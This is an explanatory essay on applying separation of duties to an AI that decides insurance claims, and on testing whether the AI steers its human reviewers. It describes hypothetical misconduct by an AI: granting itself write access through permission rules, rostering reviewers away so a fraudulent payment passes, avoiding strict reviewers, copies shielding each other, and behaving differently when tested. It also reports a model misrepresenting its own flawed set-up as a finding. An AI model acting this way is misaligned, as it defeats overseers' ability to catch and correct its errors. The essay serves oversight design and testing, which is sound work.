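In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder brought a version of the rule into computer security under the name "separation of privilege". They credited R. Needham with pointing out its relevance to computers in 1973. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one because different people can hold the keys, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat the protection (quoted in Shostack + Friends' 2005 blog post *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*).

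Separation of duties guards against mistakes and deception by outsiders as well as breaches of trust by insiders. It is therefore useful even when an AI has no motive to hide anything, since the AI can still make an error or accept a forged invoice.

David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney applied the bookkeepers' version to computers in 1987. They argued that most businesses care more about keeping records correct than keeping them secret. *Commercial Security* explains that a stock list or ledger describes something real, so someone can check it by counting the stock or the money. In Clark and Wilson's example of a purchase, one person orders the goods, another records their arrival, another records the invoice and another authorises payment. Someone who did all four could order from a company that doesn't exist and pay it.

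In Clark and Wilson's model, people can change important records only by running approved procedures, and a list specifies who may run which procedure on which records. Anyone who can change the list for a procedure must not be able to run that procedure. The insurer's AI runs the claims procedure, so under this rule the AI should have no part in deciding who may run or check that procedure.

Clark and Wilson's paper prompted a workshop that October, which NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records. But a system can be sound without following their model exactly. Nash and Poland, two security consultants, found that a widely used product for protecting financial transactions enforced a sensible policy, including separation of duties, but did not meet Clark and Wilson's rules.

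NIST, the American standards agency, includes the principle in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue it slightly revised in August 2025. Control AC-5, *Separation of Duties*, requires an organisation to identify and document which duties of individuals need separating, and then to set access permissions to match.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* reproduces the control's discussion, which adds that staff who administer access should not also administer audits. The discussion advises organisations to consider all their systems together, because a violation can span several. The insurer's AI administers its reviewers' access and, through the queue, much of the audit. A company should list the AI alongside its employees when it documents duties, because reading "individuals" literally could lead it to leave the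 AI out.

### Separating roles and separating cases

Under static separation, nobody may ever hold both roles in a specified pair. For example, a company might bar anyone who can add suppliers to its payment system from approving payments to any supplier. An auditor can check this by comparing the lists of people who hold each role.

Under dynamic separation, a person may hold both roles but may not use both on the same case. *Results in Workflow Resiliency* (Fong, 2018) gives a classic example in which different people must create and approve a payment. A clerk can create one payment and approve another that a colleague created. This suits small teams because everyone can do every job, but the system has to record who did what on each payment. Nash and Poland describe a real commercial policy of this kind that the military-style security mechanisms of their day could not enforce alone.

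At the insurer, dynamic separation works well among the reviewers. Someone who advised a customer on a claim can still review other customers' claims. But dynamic separation does little to restrain the AI, because the AI decides all 10,000 claims. The company needs static separation for the AI, so that the system that decides claims never also controls the people who review them.

Dynamic separation can even give a scheduler another way to influence who reviews a claim. Suppose that, on each difficult storm claim, the AI asks the storm specialist to phone the policyholder about a missing document. The rule then bars her from reviewing those claims because she has worked on them. Anyone reading the log would see the rule working as intended. The insurer could prevent this by reserving a few claims for her review before anyone starts work on them.

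### Why the power to change permissions matters most

A reviewer who can open one photograph in an archive has one piece of evidence, but someone who controls access to the archive can open or close it to everyone and then undo the change. This risk is hard to see from a list of current permissions.

An access matrix is a table with a row for each person or program, a column for each record and a list of rights in each cell. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) uses it to study how rights spread. In one example, Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and becomes their owner. Sam then gives Joe the right to run Code and read Data. An owner can give these rights to anyone and take them back.

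At the insurer, part of the matrix might look like this:

| | Roster | Review log |
|---|---|---|
| Claims AI | own | read |
| Storm specialist | read | read, write |
| Motor specialist | read | read, write |

The AI can read the log of what reviewers found but can't alter it. Now suppose that the software also follows two rules:

- The owner of the roster may name anyone as shift lead.
- The shift lead may give anyone write access to the review log.

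Both rules are convenient because shift leads change every week and new reviewers need access to the log. But they also let the AI name itself shift lead and then give itself write access. It could then delete a reviewer's finding, even though the table listed no such right before those two steps.

Real products have similar settings. GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, offers an AI reviewer as part of its Copilot assistant. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) explains that an app with permission to write administration settings can change how much effort the AI reviewer puts into a project and whether it follows the project's own instructions. GitHub sensibly does not let apps change the corresponding settings for a whole company. However, a coding agent with the project-level permission could still make the reviewer check its work less thoroughly, without changing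 the reviewer's comments.

### What no algorithm can decide

Before giving the AI control of the roster, the insurer wants to know whether that control could ever lead to write access to the log. Harrison and colleagues call this the safety question. A command leaks a right if it puts that right into a cell of the access matrix that did not contain it. A starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Since an owner can always give rights away, Harrison and colleagues advise leaving trusted people out of the matrix before asking the safety question.

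In their model, each command checks whether certain rights are present. If they are, it carries out a list of simple operations that add or delete rights, or create or destroy users or records. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question correctly for every system of this kind.

Harrison and colleagues showed that a permission system can simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. They represented each square of the tape as a user and each symbol as a right that the user holds. The system's commands imitate the machine's moves, creating a new user whenever the machine needs more tape. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can tell for every Turing machine whether it will reach that state, so no algorithm can tell for every permission system whether a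 right will leak.

*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li, 2006) later corrected two errors elsewhere in the original paper. It also showed that the question remains undecidable under several other definitions of a leak, including the more natural one in which a right appears in a cell that did not have it at the start.

The result is easy to overstate. Harrison and colleagues point out that people can still prove individual systems safe, and that an algorithm may exist for a whole class of systems. Several restrictions make the question decidable:

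| Restriction | How hard the question becomes |
|---|---|
| Each command performs only one operation | Decidable, but probably very slow in the worst case |
| Nobody can create new users or records | Decidable, but possibly very slow |
| Rights are never removed, and each command checks one condition | Decidable, but possibly very slow |
| Graham–Denning scheme, a fixed set of commands for owners and others | Doubling the system's size multiplies the time by up to about eight |
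| Take-grant model, in which two rights control all sharing | Doubling the system's size roughly doubles the time |

The first two results come from Harrison and colleagues, who admit that systems with one operation per command are "not terribly realistic". Even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations. *Access Control Systems* gives the results for permanent rights and the take-grant model. Li and Tripunitara found the fast method for the Graham–Denning scheme in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*. They call it a "myth" that safety is undecidable whenever owners control access to their own records.

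The insurer can use a simpler method if it stops the AI from creating accounts or records. It starts with the present matrix, applies every command that could add a right, ignores all deletions, and repeats until nothing new appears. With seven accounts, three records and four kinds of right, the matrix has room for only

7 × 3 × 4 = 84

entries, so the process soon ends. If the AI still lacks write access to the log, no sequence of commands can give it that access. If the AI does gain it, the danger may be a false alarm, because a real command might have deleted a right that a later step needed. Removing a convenient rule is still a small price for a clear answer.

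The safety question is also limited to rights that someone gains, whereas a reviewer's usual problem is losing them. A system could be safe in Harrison and colleagues' sense even if the AI locked every reviewer out of the photographs. The insurer should therefore also use the method to find every account that could ever gain the power to remove a reviewer's access.

### When the approvers are absent

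A rule that requires several people can also fail because too few are available. In *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*, Wang and Li describe a university that sends out grant proposals in five steps. The rules require four people: one to prepare the proposal, one to draw up the budget, one to review the regulations, and one to review the accounts and submit the proposal. The process is satisfiable if the university can assign each step to someone qualified without breaking these rules.

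Working out who can do each step can be very slow when a process has many steps, even if the only rule is that certain steps need different people. It is much easier for most real processes because they have few steps. If a five-step process has five or more qualified people for some step, at least one of them will always be left after the other four steps are assigned, so a scheduler needs to check only the steps with fewer than five.

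Resiliency asks whether the process can still run when people are absent. Wang and Li call a process statically resilient up to t absences if it can run whichever t people are missing from the start. When a case needs q approvals from n equally qualified people, this is true if

n − t ≥ q

Suppose any two of the insurer's three qualified reviewers must approve payments above $100,000. The insurer can still approve these payments if one reviewer is absent, but not if two are.

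In the week after a storm, the AI proposes paying $120,000 to a repair company that did no repairs. Two of the three reviewers have worked six days in a row, so the AI gives them both Thursday off. The payment is due that day, and one reviewer isn't enough to meet the approval rule. However, the insurer has an emergency exception that allows a single approval if waiting would miss a deadline. The remaining reviewer, who knows little about storm repairs and has a full queue, approves the payment.

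The AI could not change the approval rule, and both reviewers needed their rest, but the payment required two keys on Wednesday and only one on Thursday. Dos Santos and Ranise (2017) warn in *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* that such security rules can make a process impossible to complete without breaking them. Companies therefore write exceptions, and whoever can trigger an exception has some control over the rule.

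Averages give false comfort here. If each reviewer is absent one day in ten, independently of the others, at least two will be absent on

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8% of days. An insurer might reasonably accept that risk if absences were a matter of luck. If the AI sets the roster knowing which payments are due, the exception could apply to all the payments that most need a second look. Fong accordingly describes resiliency as surviving an adversarial environment that removes workers. The AI doesn't have to be an adversary for this to be the right standard, since a roster that minimises overtime might rest both reviewers just after every storm.

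Absences can also change while a case is in progress. Wang and Li's strictest standard, dynamic resiliency, allows people to leave and return between steps, with at most t absent at once. Suppose a payment needs approvals from two different people. Reviewers A and B may give the first on Monday, and B and C may give the second on Tuesday. The payment can still be approved if any one person is absent both days. But if A is off on Monday, B has to give the first approval. If C is then off on Tuesday, the AI has blocked the payment with only one person absent each day, because only B is qualified to give the second approval and B already gave the first.

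Checking for this is very hard in large organisations, but this example has only four possibilities each day (nobody is absent, or A, B or C is), so a manager could check all 16 combinations by hand.

The insurer could train a fourth reviewer, so that two people could still approve a request when two others were absent. *Resiliency Policies in Access Control*, by Li, Wang and Tripunitara, describes stronger policies that require several separate teams to remain after any given number of people leave. The insurer would need five qualified people (2 × 2 + 1) to keep two separate pairs of approvers after one absence.

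It would be cheaper to bar the scheduler from giving more than one of the three approvers the same day off, as long as a person sets that limit and the AI can't change it. The exception also needs fixing, and one option is to have a finance director whose hours the AI doesn't set give the missing approval. Blocking every such payment until both reviewers return would better prevent fraud, but it could leave an honest customer without a roof.

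### Who may approve an AI agent's code

Programmers have already had to decide how separation of duties applies to AI agents. On GitHub, a person proposes a change to a project's code by opening a pull request, which others can examine before the change is added. Many projects require at least one approval. When a person gives Copilot's cloud agent a task, the agent can write the code and open the pull request itself.

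GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that if a project requires approvals, "your approval of a Copilot pull request won't count toward the required number", so another reviewer has to approve it. GitHub had earlier explained that this rule applies to the person who asked Copilot for the change. In the summer of 2025, that person could not approve the pull request at all.

Without this rule, a programmer could ask the agent for a change and approve it alone, even in a project that bars her from approving code she wrote herself. GitHub in effect treats the programmer and her agent as one party, which is right because the agent acts on her instructions.

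By default, a person must also approve automated workflows before they run on the agent's changes, since those workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (March 2026) announced that a project's administrators could turn off this requirement to get test results sooner.

Copilot's AI reviewer complicates the separation of duties. In August, GitHub (2026) extended its automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own agent. On 1 September, GitHub announced that the reviewer could give approvals that count towards the required number (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is in preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and an approval lapses if anyone adds new code.

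GitHub's announcements do not make clear whether Copilot's reviewer can give the required approval to code that Copilot's agent wrote. If it can, a project that requires one approval could accept a change that no person has read. Administrators should check this on a test project before switching the feature on.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben* ("Copilot can now approve pull requests"), observes that a rule requiring one approval doesn't check whether a human gave it. Companies often adopt such a rule to keep a promise in a customer contract or a security certification, so the programmers shouldn't decide alone whether Copilot's approval counts. Cornelißen also notes that Copilot does not review the files that list the outside software a project uses, although attackers can use these files to insert malicious code. GitHub advises customers to add a human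 review.

Another weakness is that programmers can rewrite the rules an AI reviewer applies to their own changes. GitHub explains that Copilot reads a project's review instructions from the version of the code that contains the proposed changes. This lets programmers test new instructions before adopting them, but it also lets them ask Copilot to concentrate on readability, for example, when it reviews their work. A human who reads the whole pull request would see the edit, but if Copilot's approval is the only one required, perhaps nobody will. The insurer would have the same problem if its AI wrote the reviewers' checklist.

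### Two copies of one model

An employer might have one copy of an AI model decide claims and another check them, with separate accounts, separate instructions and no way to communicate. A good test of whether the copies count as two parties is Saltzer and Schroeder's standard that no single accident, deception or breach of trust should be enough to compromise the system.

An accidental flaw from training will be in both copies. If the model learnt to treat every flat roof as felt, the checker will probably agree with the wrongful refusal. A forged invoice that fools one copy also has a good chance of fooling the other. And if training gave the model a goal that inspection would threaten, both copies would have that goal and might protect each other without communicating.

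Wang and Li argue that a rule requiring two people loses much of its purpose if they are close relatives, who are more likely to collude, so they suggest requiring people without a conflict of interest. A similar concern applies to two copies of a model, which judge claims more alike than a married couple does.

A second copy can still be useful. Language models' answers vary between attempts, so the second copy may catch a slip such as a misread date. Separate accounts also help if a thief steals one password. The second copy might catch more errors if it sees the original photographs while the first saw only a summary.

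Suppose 75 of the insurer's 100 wrongful refusals in a week come from mistakes that every copy shares, and the other 25 from chance slips. If a second copy rechecks all 10,000 claims and catches every slip, 75 wrongful refusals remain, and a third copy would not reduce that number. Adding copies can remove only the chance mistakes. Nobody knows what proportion of mistakes are shared, and it probably varies from task to task.

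Using different models as reviewers is better than using the same model for every review. For reviews at its "balanced" setting, GitHub now uses three reviewer models and a fourth to combine their findings. But Kim and colleagues found that even different models often make the same mistakes. Also, if the same company chooses and instructs all the reviewers, one bad instruction can affect them all.

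The insurer should therefore count all copies of a model as one party under a two-party rule, however many accounts they have. A different model should count for more, but it is a weak substitute for a person when the stakes are high. A human reviewer isn't automatically a separate party either. If the AI sets her hours, chooses her cases and influences her pay, she is about as independent of it as an auditor is of the polluting plant that hires him.

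### Costs and small teams

Separating duties takes staff time. If the insurer makes 200 payments above $20,000 in a week and each second approval takes 25 minutes, those approvals take about 83 hours, more than the weekly hours of two full-time reviewers. Separation is impossible when there is no second person to approve the work, as with a village charity that has one treasurer or a programmer who works alone.

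Organisations in this position can partly make up for the missing separation with a compensating check. This is usually a later review by an outsider, such as a retired accountant who looks through the charity's payments each month. At the insurer, someone from another department could examine a random tenth of the large payments, which would take about eight hours a week.

If a fault causes three wrong payments a week, the chance that at least one of them has entered the outsider's sample after eight weeks is

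1 − 0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.92

By then the company has made 24 wrong payments. A second approver who catches 80% of errors would have stopped about 19 of them. Later review therefore suits decisions that the company can reverse. It can pay a wrongly refused claim with interest and an apology, though that does little for someone who has already spent the winter under a leaking roof. It may never recover money from a repair company that has disappeared, so a second person should still approve the largest payments in advance.

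AI review can help small teams too. Cornelißen argues that lone programmers have usually switched off or worked around the approval rule, and that a machine's review is better than none. Machine review may also be better than none in a larger team that gets 30 routine updates a week and has stopped reading them. Cornelißen suggests letting Copilot approve changes to manuals, tests and translations while people keep control of code that handles logins, payments or outside software. This is a reasonable compromise if the team is honest with its customers about which approvals came from a machine.

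The outsider needs protection from the AI too. As with the random review of claims, the AI should play no part in making the list she samples from. She also needs to report to someone who can stop the payments. If the insurer can spare her for only one day a month, it would do better to pick a date the AI doesn't know than to let the AI find a convenient time.

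## How to test whether an AI steers its overseers

The outsider who samples the insurer's payments may find mistakes, but she can't tell from them whether the AI's rosters, queues and permissions kept the reviewers from finding them first. Suppose the storm specialist has seen three storm claims this quarter while her colleagues have seen 57. The roster would look the same whether the AI had lost the rule that sends storm claims to her, had learnt that she is slow, or was avoiding her because she finds its mistakes.

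### Error, side effect and intent

An AI steers by error when it acts on a wrong fact or a missing rule, much as Luna overlooked lateness after losing its handbook. The insurer can check what information the AI had when it made the roster, restore the missing rule and see whether the AI gives the storm claims back to the specialist. Errors should also sometimes help inspection. If each error were as likely to help as to harm, the chance that ten unrelated errors would all harm inspection would be about 1 in 1,000. But harm is more likely, because a careful arrangement is easier to damage than to improve, so a run of harmful errors is only a reason to look further.

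Steering is a side effect when the AI pursues a target unrelated to inspection. For example, an AI rewarded for speed learns that careful reviewers take longer and gives them less to do. It would then probably avoid slow reviewers even on claims it decided correctly. If the company retrains the AI without counting review time, the pattern should fade.

Steering is intentional when the AI arranges the work in order to keep a fault from being found. The difficulty is that strict reviewers are often slow, so avoiding slow people and avoiding strict people usually produce the same roster. Two kinds of reviewer can separate the explanations:

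| Reviewer | If the AI avoids slow work | If the AI avoids detection |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and strict | Gets many difficult claims | Gets few |
| Slow and lenient | Gets few | Gets many |

A team of six may not include either kind. Intent would also be more likely if the AI avoided strict reviewers mainly on claims it had decided wrongly, or if it began steering through permissions after the company took away its control of rosters. But an AI trained to keep the number of overturned decisions low could favour lenient reviewers without any plan to hide its faults, so the company needs to know what the AI was trained to do before calling the behaviour intentional.

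The insurer also shouldn't conclude that the AI acted intentionally just because it has ruled out the other two causes. It should be able to answer "unknown". The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, sends undercover testers through its checkpoints with fake weapons. When a screener misses one, the tester records whether the screener lacked knowledge, lacked skill or failed to treat the procedure as important. *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes testers who gave the same cause for most of the failures that GAO's auditors observed. The testers explained that they chose that cause by default after ruling out the other two.

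### A preference for its own work

A side effect can also come from poor judgement. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six recent models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard the group expects of its employees. A model may also fail to recognise that a person's work is better than its own. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) cites a documented bias in which models acting as judges favour their own output.

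A preference like this could distort routing at the insurer. Suppose the storm specialist overturns 20 of the AI's decisions in a quarter and is right about 18 of them. The AI compares each correction with its own decision and prefers its own in 15 cases, so it records her accuracy as 25% instead of 90%. A colleague who overturned nothing has no recorded mistakes. If the AI then sends difficult claims to the reviewers with the best accuracy scores, the specialist will stop getting them, even though the AI is trying to do what the company wants.

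A model's preference for its own work may not extend to every task. Guey and Bougault tested whether four models would accept corrections to text they had written. A program confirmed that each draft broke an instruction and that the correction fixed it. The models showed little or no preference for their own drafts. Checking whether a payment exceeds a policy limit is similar, because a program can do it. Deciding whether a photograph shows a felt roof takes more judgement, so the bias seen in models acting as judges is probably a better guide for that task.

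The insurer can test its AI by replacing some of the AI's wrong decisions with equally wrong ones from another model. If the AI still prefers the wrong decisions to the specialist's corrections, it is a poor judge of claims in general and isn't favoring its own decisions. The specialist loses her storm claims whether the cause is poor judgment or favoritism, but each cause needs a different fix.

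### Comparing the AI's assignments with a lottery

The most direct way to measure steering is to let the AI manage some of the reviews and a lottery manage the rest:

1. A person outside the AI's control takes the cases due for review and puts each one at random into an AI group or a lottery group.
2. The AI chooses the reviewer, the day and the place in the queue for its own group. A random draw does the same for the other group, within limits such as holidays.
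3. The reviewers work through both groups without knowing which is which.
4. The company compares the share of faults that reviewers catch in each group.

If the AI uses its knowledge of the reviewers well, they should find more faults than they would if claims were assigned by lottery, because it can send storm claims to the storm specialist. If they find only as many, the company gains nothing from the matching. If they find fewer, something in the AI's arrangements is lowering the chance of finding faults.

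For the last step, the insurer needs faults whose number and location it already knows. A random 500 cases contain about five wrongful refusals, so with real faults alone, each group would have only two or three a week, and nobody would know how many the reviewers had missed.

### Seeded faults at the airport

Airports have long tested screeners with threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener spots it and gives the screener feedback. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that real threats are so rare that screeners become less inclined to report one, and that the projected images make threats appear more often. Many countries require the system. At many European airports,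 screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. Earlier studies found rates of about 80% to 90%. These rates may overstate how well screeners detect real threats, because some of the projected images look fake. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene. A weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. These problems affected 65% of images projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected onto bags.

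As an illustration, suppose screeners caught every one of the unrealistic images. Their detection rate for the others would then be

(0.88 − 0.34) ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.82

This is still high, and Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system serves its purpose. The insurer could make its seeded faults more realistic by copying real wrongful refusals from past years and changing the names and dates. It would have to keep letters about planted claims from reaching customers and remove those claims from its records of the AI's accuracy.

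If the insurer counted only the bad decisions that reviewers overturned, it would reward a reviewer who overturned everything. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out the four possible results of a screening decision. A screener can stop or clear a bag that contains a threat, and can stop or clear a harmless one. The insurer should also count how often reviewers overturn sound decisions, which is the equivalent of stopping a harmless bag.

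Faults planted in the review queue test the reviewers, their workload and their access to records, but not whether the AI would have sent those cases for review. To test that, the company has to plant faults among all 10,000 decisions before the AI picks the 500 for review. If the company planted 20 a week for ten weeks, a random choice would send about ten of the 200 to reviewers, and an AI that is good at judging risk should send many more. If the AI sent one or none, bad luck would be a very unlikely explanation, because a random choice would do that badly only about once in 2,500 tries.

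### How many faults to plant

Suppose reviewers catch 75% of seeded faults when a lottery manages their work, and the insurer wants to know whether the rate falls to 60% when the AI manages it. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. The usual approximation for the number of seeded faults in each group is

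(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.40) ÷ (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 149

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The middle term measures how much the results vary by luck, and the last is the square of the difference the company is looking for. The insurer therefore needs about 150 seeded faults in each group, or 300 in all. Smaller falls take many more:

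| Catch rate falls from 75% to | Seeded faults in each group |
|---|---|
| 45% | About 40 |
| 60% | About 150 |
| 65% | About 325 |
| 70% | About 1,250 |

Planting 300 at a rate of 25 a week takes 12 weeks and about ten hours of reviewing time each week. A small insurer can therefore detect a large effect within a quarter, but it would need nearly two years to detect a five-point fall.

Planting 25 faults a week also makes faults about six times as common among 500 randomly chosen cases. If claims reviewers respond as baggage screeners do, they will become more alert, and the catch rates in both groups will be higher than in an ordinary week. The comparison between the groups is still fair, but the company shouldn't quote either rate as its normal performance.

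### Six reviewers are too few to divide

Putting three reviewers under the AI and the other three under the lottery would probably give the wrong answer, because the two groups would differ in skill. Suppose the AI has no effect and, as before, three reviewers catch 80% of faults and three catch 40%. There are 20 ways to choose the AI's group. In two of them, all the careful reviewers end up together, and the groups' catch rates differ by 40 percentage points. In the other 18, one group has two careful reviewers and the other has one, which gives average catch rates of 67% and 53%. Every split produces a false difference of at least 13 points, almost as large as the effect the insurer is looking for.

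The company should instead randomise cases within each reviewer, so that she handles some under the AI's arrangements and some under the lottery's. Her skill then affects both groups, so the company can compare her results between them. It should also compare the overall catch rates, because the AI may be steering by choosing who gets which case. If the overall rate is lower under the AI's arrangements but each reviewer does equally well in both groups, the AI is probably sending more of the faults to the weaker reviewers. If each reviewer does worse on the AI's cases, the more likely reasons are a heavy workload, closed records or claims outside her expertise.

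With 300 seeded faults and six reviewers, each reviewer would see about 25 from each group. That is too few to judge anyone individually, since chance alone could shift one person's measured difference by 25 percentage points in either direction. The company should tell the reviewers this, or they may suspect that they are the ones being tested.

Randomising single cases doesn't work for tiredness, which builds up over a whole day. To test the AI's rosters, the company has to randomise days, with the AI planning some of a reviewer's days and the lottery planning others. Results from the same day tend to resemble each other, so each fault adds less information. If a reviewer sees five seeded faults a day and the correlation between results on the same day is 0.1, the required number rises by a factor of

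1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4

or from 150 to 210 in each group.

### Back-checks of cases nobody saw

Each week 9,500 of the AI's decisions go out without human review. Back-checks of these cases can reveal kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant as a test. In Gujarat, engineering colleges did back-checks by repeating pollution readings that auditors had already taken, but the insurer's back-checks should concentrate on cases that nobody has reviewed.

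A person draws two random samples from the complete list of claims, one from the claims that reviewers saw and one from those they didn't. An experienced claims assessor whose work the AI doesn't manage then uses the original documents to judge the AI's first decision on each claim, without knowing which sample the claim came from. If the AI is good at picking risky claims for review, the reviewed sample should contain more wrong decisions.

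Suppose the company draws 1,200 reviewed cases and 1,200 unreviewed cases over a year, and the assessor finds four wrongful refusals among the reviewed cases and 14 among the unreviewed ones. If both groups had the same error rate, a gap at least this large would appear only about 3% of the time. The AI's selection would then very likely be worse than random selection at catching errors. The company would still not know why, but it could read the 14 files and look for what they have in common.

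Rereading 2,400 cases at 25 minutes each takes 1,000 hours, or about 19 hours a week over a year. That is a lot for a company with six reviewers, and it is the main reason to use seeded faults for narrower questions. The company can save time by including the random cases it already reviews in the unseen sample, if the AI played no part in choosing those cases or their reviewers.

### Auditing old rosters and permissions

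The easiest test uses records the company already has. Courts offer a precedent, because parties to a case have a strong interest in which judges hear it. Legal researchers had long assumed that US federal appeals courts chose their three-judge panels at random. In 2015 Adam Chilton and Marin Levy tested this in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*. They wrote software to generate random panels, compared these with the actual panels, and found evidence that the actual ones were not random. Court staff have practical reasons not to assign judges at random, such as the judges' calendars, so the finding doesn't show that anyone was trying to influence a case.

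The insurer can do the same with its rosters. It simulates thousands of random assignments that respect everyone's holidays, hours and qualifications, then checks where the AI's real roster falls among them. In the simplest case, six equally available reviewers share 60 storm claims. The specialist among them would get about ten on average, and three or fewer in only about 0.6% of random assignments. A count that low is stronger evidence of steering than the 0.6% alone, because a good roster would give her more than ten.

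An auditor who checks enough patterns will find one that looks suspicious by chance. With six reviewers and ten types of claim, there are 60 combinations to check, and about three will look suspicious at the 5% level even if the AI assigns claims at random. The auditor should write down which patterns she will test before looking at the data, or check whether a surprising pattern recurs in the next quarter's rosters.

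An auditor can check what happened just before each permission change. Suppose the AI or other software removed a reviewer's access to some record 40 times in a year, and each reviewer overturns at least one decision in about one week out of five. By chance, about eight of the 40 removals would follow a week in which that reviewer had overturned something. If 18 did, chance would be a poor explanation, but there could still be an innocent one, such as a rule that moves reviewers to new work after they finish a difficult case. Past records can show that reviewers tend to lose access after disagreeing with the AI, but the company needs an experiment to find out whether the disagreement is the reason.

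### Who runs the test and keeps the records

Someone whose hours, pay and access the AI doesn't control must run the test. She should keep the list of seeded faults, the lottery draws and the results where the AI can't read or change them. At the insurer, an internal auditor who reports to the board could run it. The head of claims is a worse choice if she earns a bonus for fast turnaround.

Test results can depend on who runs the test, as the TSA found. GAO's 2016 report *Aviation Security* describes how the TSA hired a contractor to repeat covert tests that local staff had been running at 40 airports. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests. The TSA then set up a headquarters team to run the same tests as the local teams. GAO compared about 15,600 tests from three six-month periods. In each period, screeners' detection rates at passenger checkpoints were higher in the local teams'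 tests, by more than the TSA's own quality limit allowed. For checked baggage, the differences stayed within the limit.

GAO's auditors saw ways that screeners could recognise a local test. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during a test. At another, a screener told the auditors that staff often recognised a test because the local team always used the same bag. Such cues could inflate the local teams' detection rates even if nobody cheated, and the agency had been reporting those rates to the White House budget office as a measure of its performance.

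The insurer shouldn't let the AI analyse the results either. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, ran on other AI models. Astra set their output limits so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities instead of a flaw in its own set-up. An AI that made a similar mistake with the insurer's data might blame the reviewers for missing faults that they couldn't see because of the permissions it had given them.

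Someone should also investigate when results are missing. According to GAO, nearly 14% of American airports reported no results from threat image projection in the 2013 financial year. Some had new X-ray machines that didn't work with the software, so staff switched the tests off for long periods. Others had old machines that couldn't send results automatically, and nobody sent them by hand. The TSA had no process for checking whether every airport had reported. If the insurer's test results are missing for a week, someone should find out why before the next week begins.

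The auditor should also set rules in advance for excluding results. The TSA's inspection office, which runs a separate set of covert tests, requires its staff to write such rules before testing starts so that they can't drop unwelcome results later. The office also chooses airports at random, and the auditor could easily copy both practices.

### What the tests can miss

People can plant only the kinds of faults they have already imagined. A reviewer could catch every planted fault for a year and still miss all 20 of the flat-roof refusals each week, because nobody would know to plant one. Testers can also choose poorly among known dangers. GAO found that the TSA office behind the local tests chose its scenarios largely by professional judgement, without using the agency's own assessment of the most likely threats. Back-checks and random sampling of claims for ordinary review help with unknown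 faults because they draw on real cases.

A test of reasonable size can also miss rare steering. If the AI steers one faulty case in 1,000 away from a careful reviewer, a test with 150 seeded faults has an 86% chance of including no such case. A company that seeds 300 faults and sees no steering can be fairly confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. That may be good enough if the AI occasionally hides a $200 refusal, but not if the one case in 1,000 is a fraudulent payment of $2 million. For payments of that size, the company would do better to have a person review every one than to look for a pattern.

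An AI may also act differently when it recognises a test, as the airport screeners could when they saw the familiar bag. Control evaluations test whether safeguards hold even if the AI is uncooperative. A good result in a test the AI recognised shows how it behaves when it expects scrutiny, which is not what the insurer wanted to know. Audits of old rosters are less prone to this problem if the AI made those rosters before anyone planned an audit. For the other designs, one clean result from an announced test should count for much less than several from tests spread over the year, on dates the AI could not have known.

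## Which powers over overseers should stay with people

The insurer would need about 12 weeks of testing to detect a large fall in its reviewers' catch rate, and nearly two years to detect a small one. The AI would keep deciding 10,000 claims a week during that time, so the company has to choose what the AI may control before it knows whether the AI steers its own oversight. A reserved power is an authority over overseers that people keep and never give to the AI being overseen.

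### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for reserving powers has four premises:

1. What overseers find depends on who looks, when they look and what they look at.
2. The AI sets all of these.
3. The AI's choices may correlate with its own faults.
4. No independent channel corrects the result.

The conclusion is that people should withhold some of these powers from the AI.

Choosing who reviews which cases can affect oversight far more than choosing when they review them, since no reviewer can catch a wrongful refusal that never reaches her. The effect of timing alone can be small. Kitchen inspectors cited only 3% to 5% fewer violations when they were tired or short of time, and a conscientious reviewer may work well on a bad roster.

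The second premise can still hold at a company where people write the AI's targets and approve its rosters, because approval leaves the AI many choices. If every storm claim must go to one of the six reviewers, there are 6²⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion, ways to share out 20 claims. A supervisor who approves one of them has ruled out only the arrangements she would have recognised as bad.

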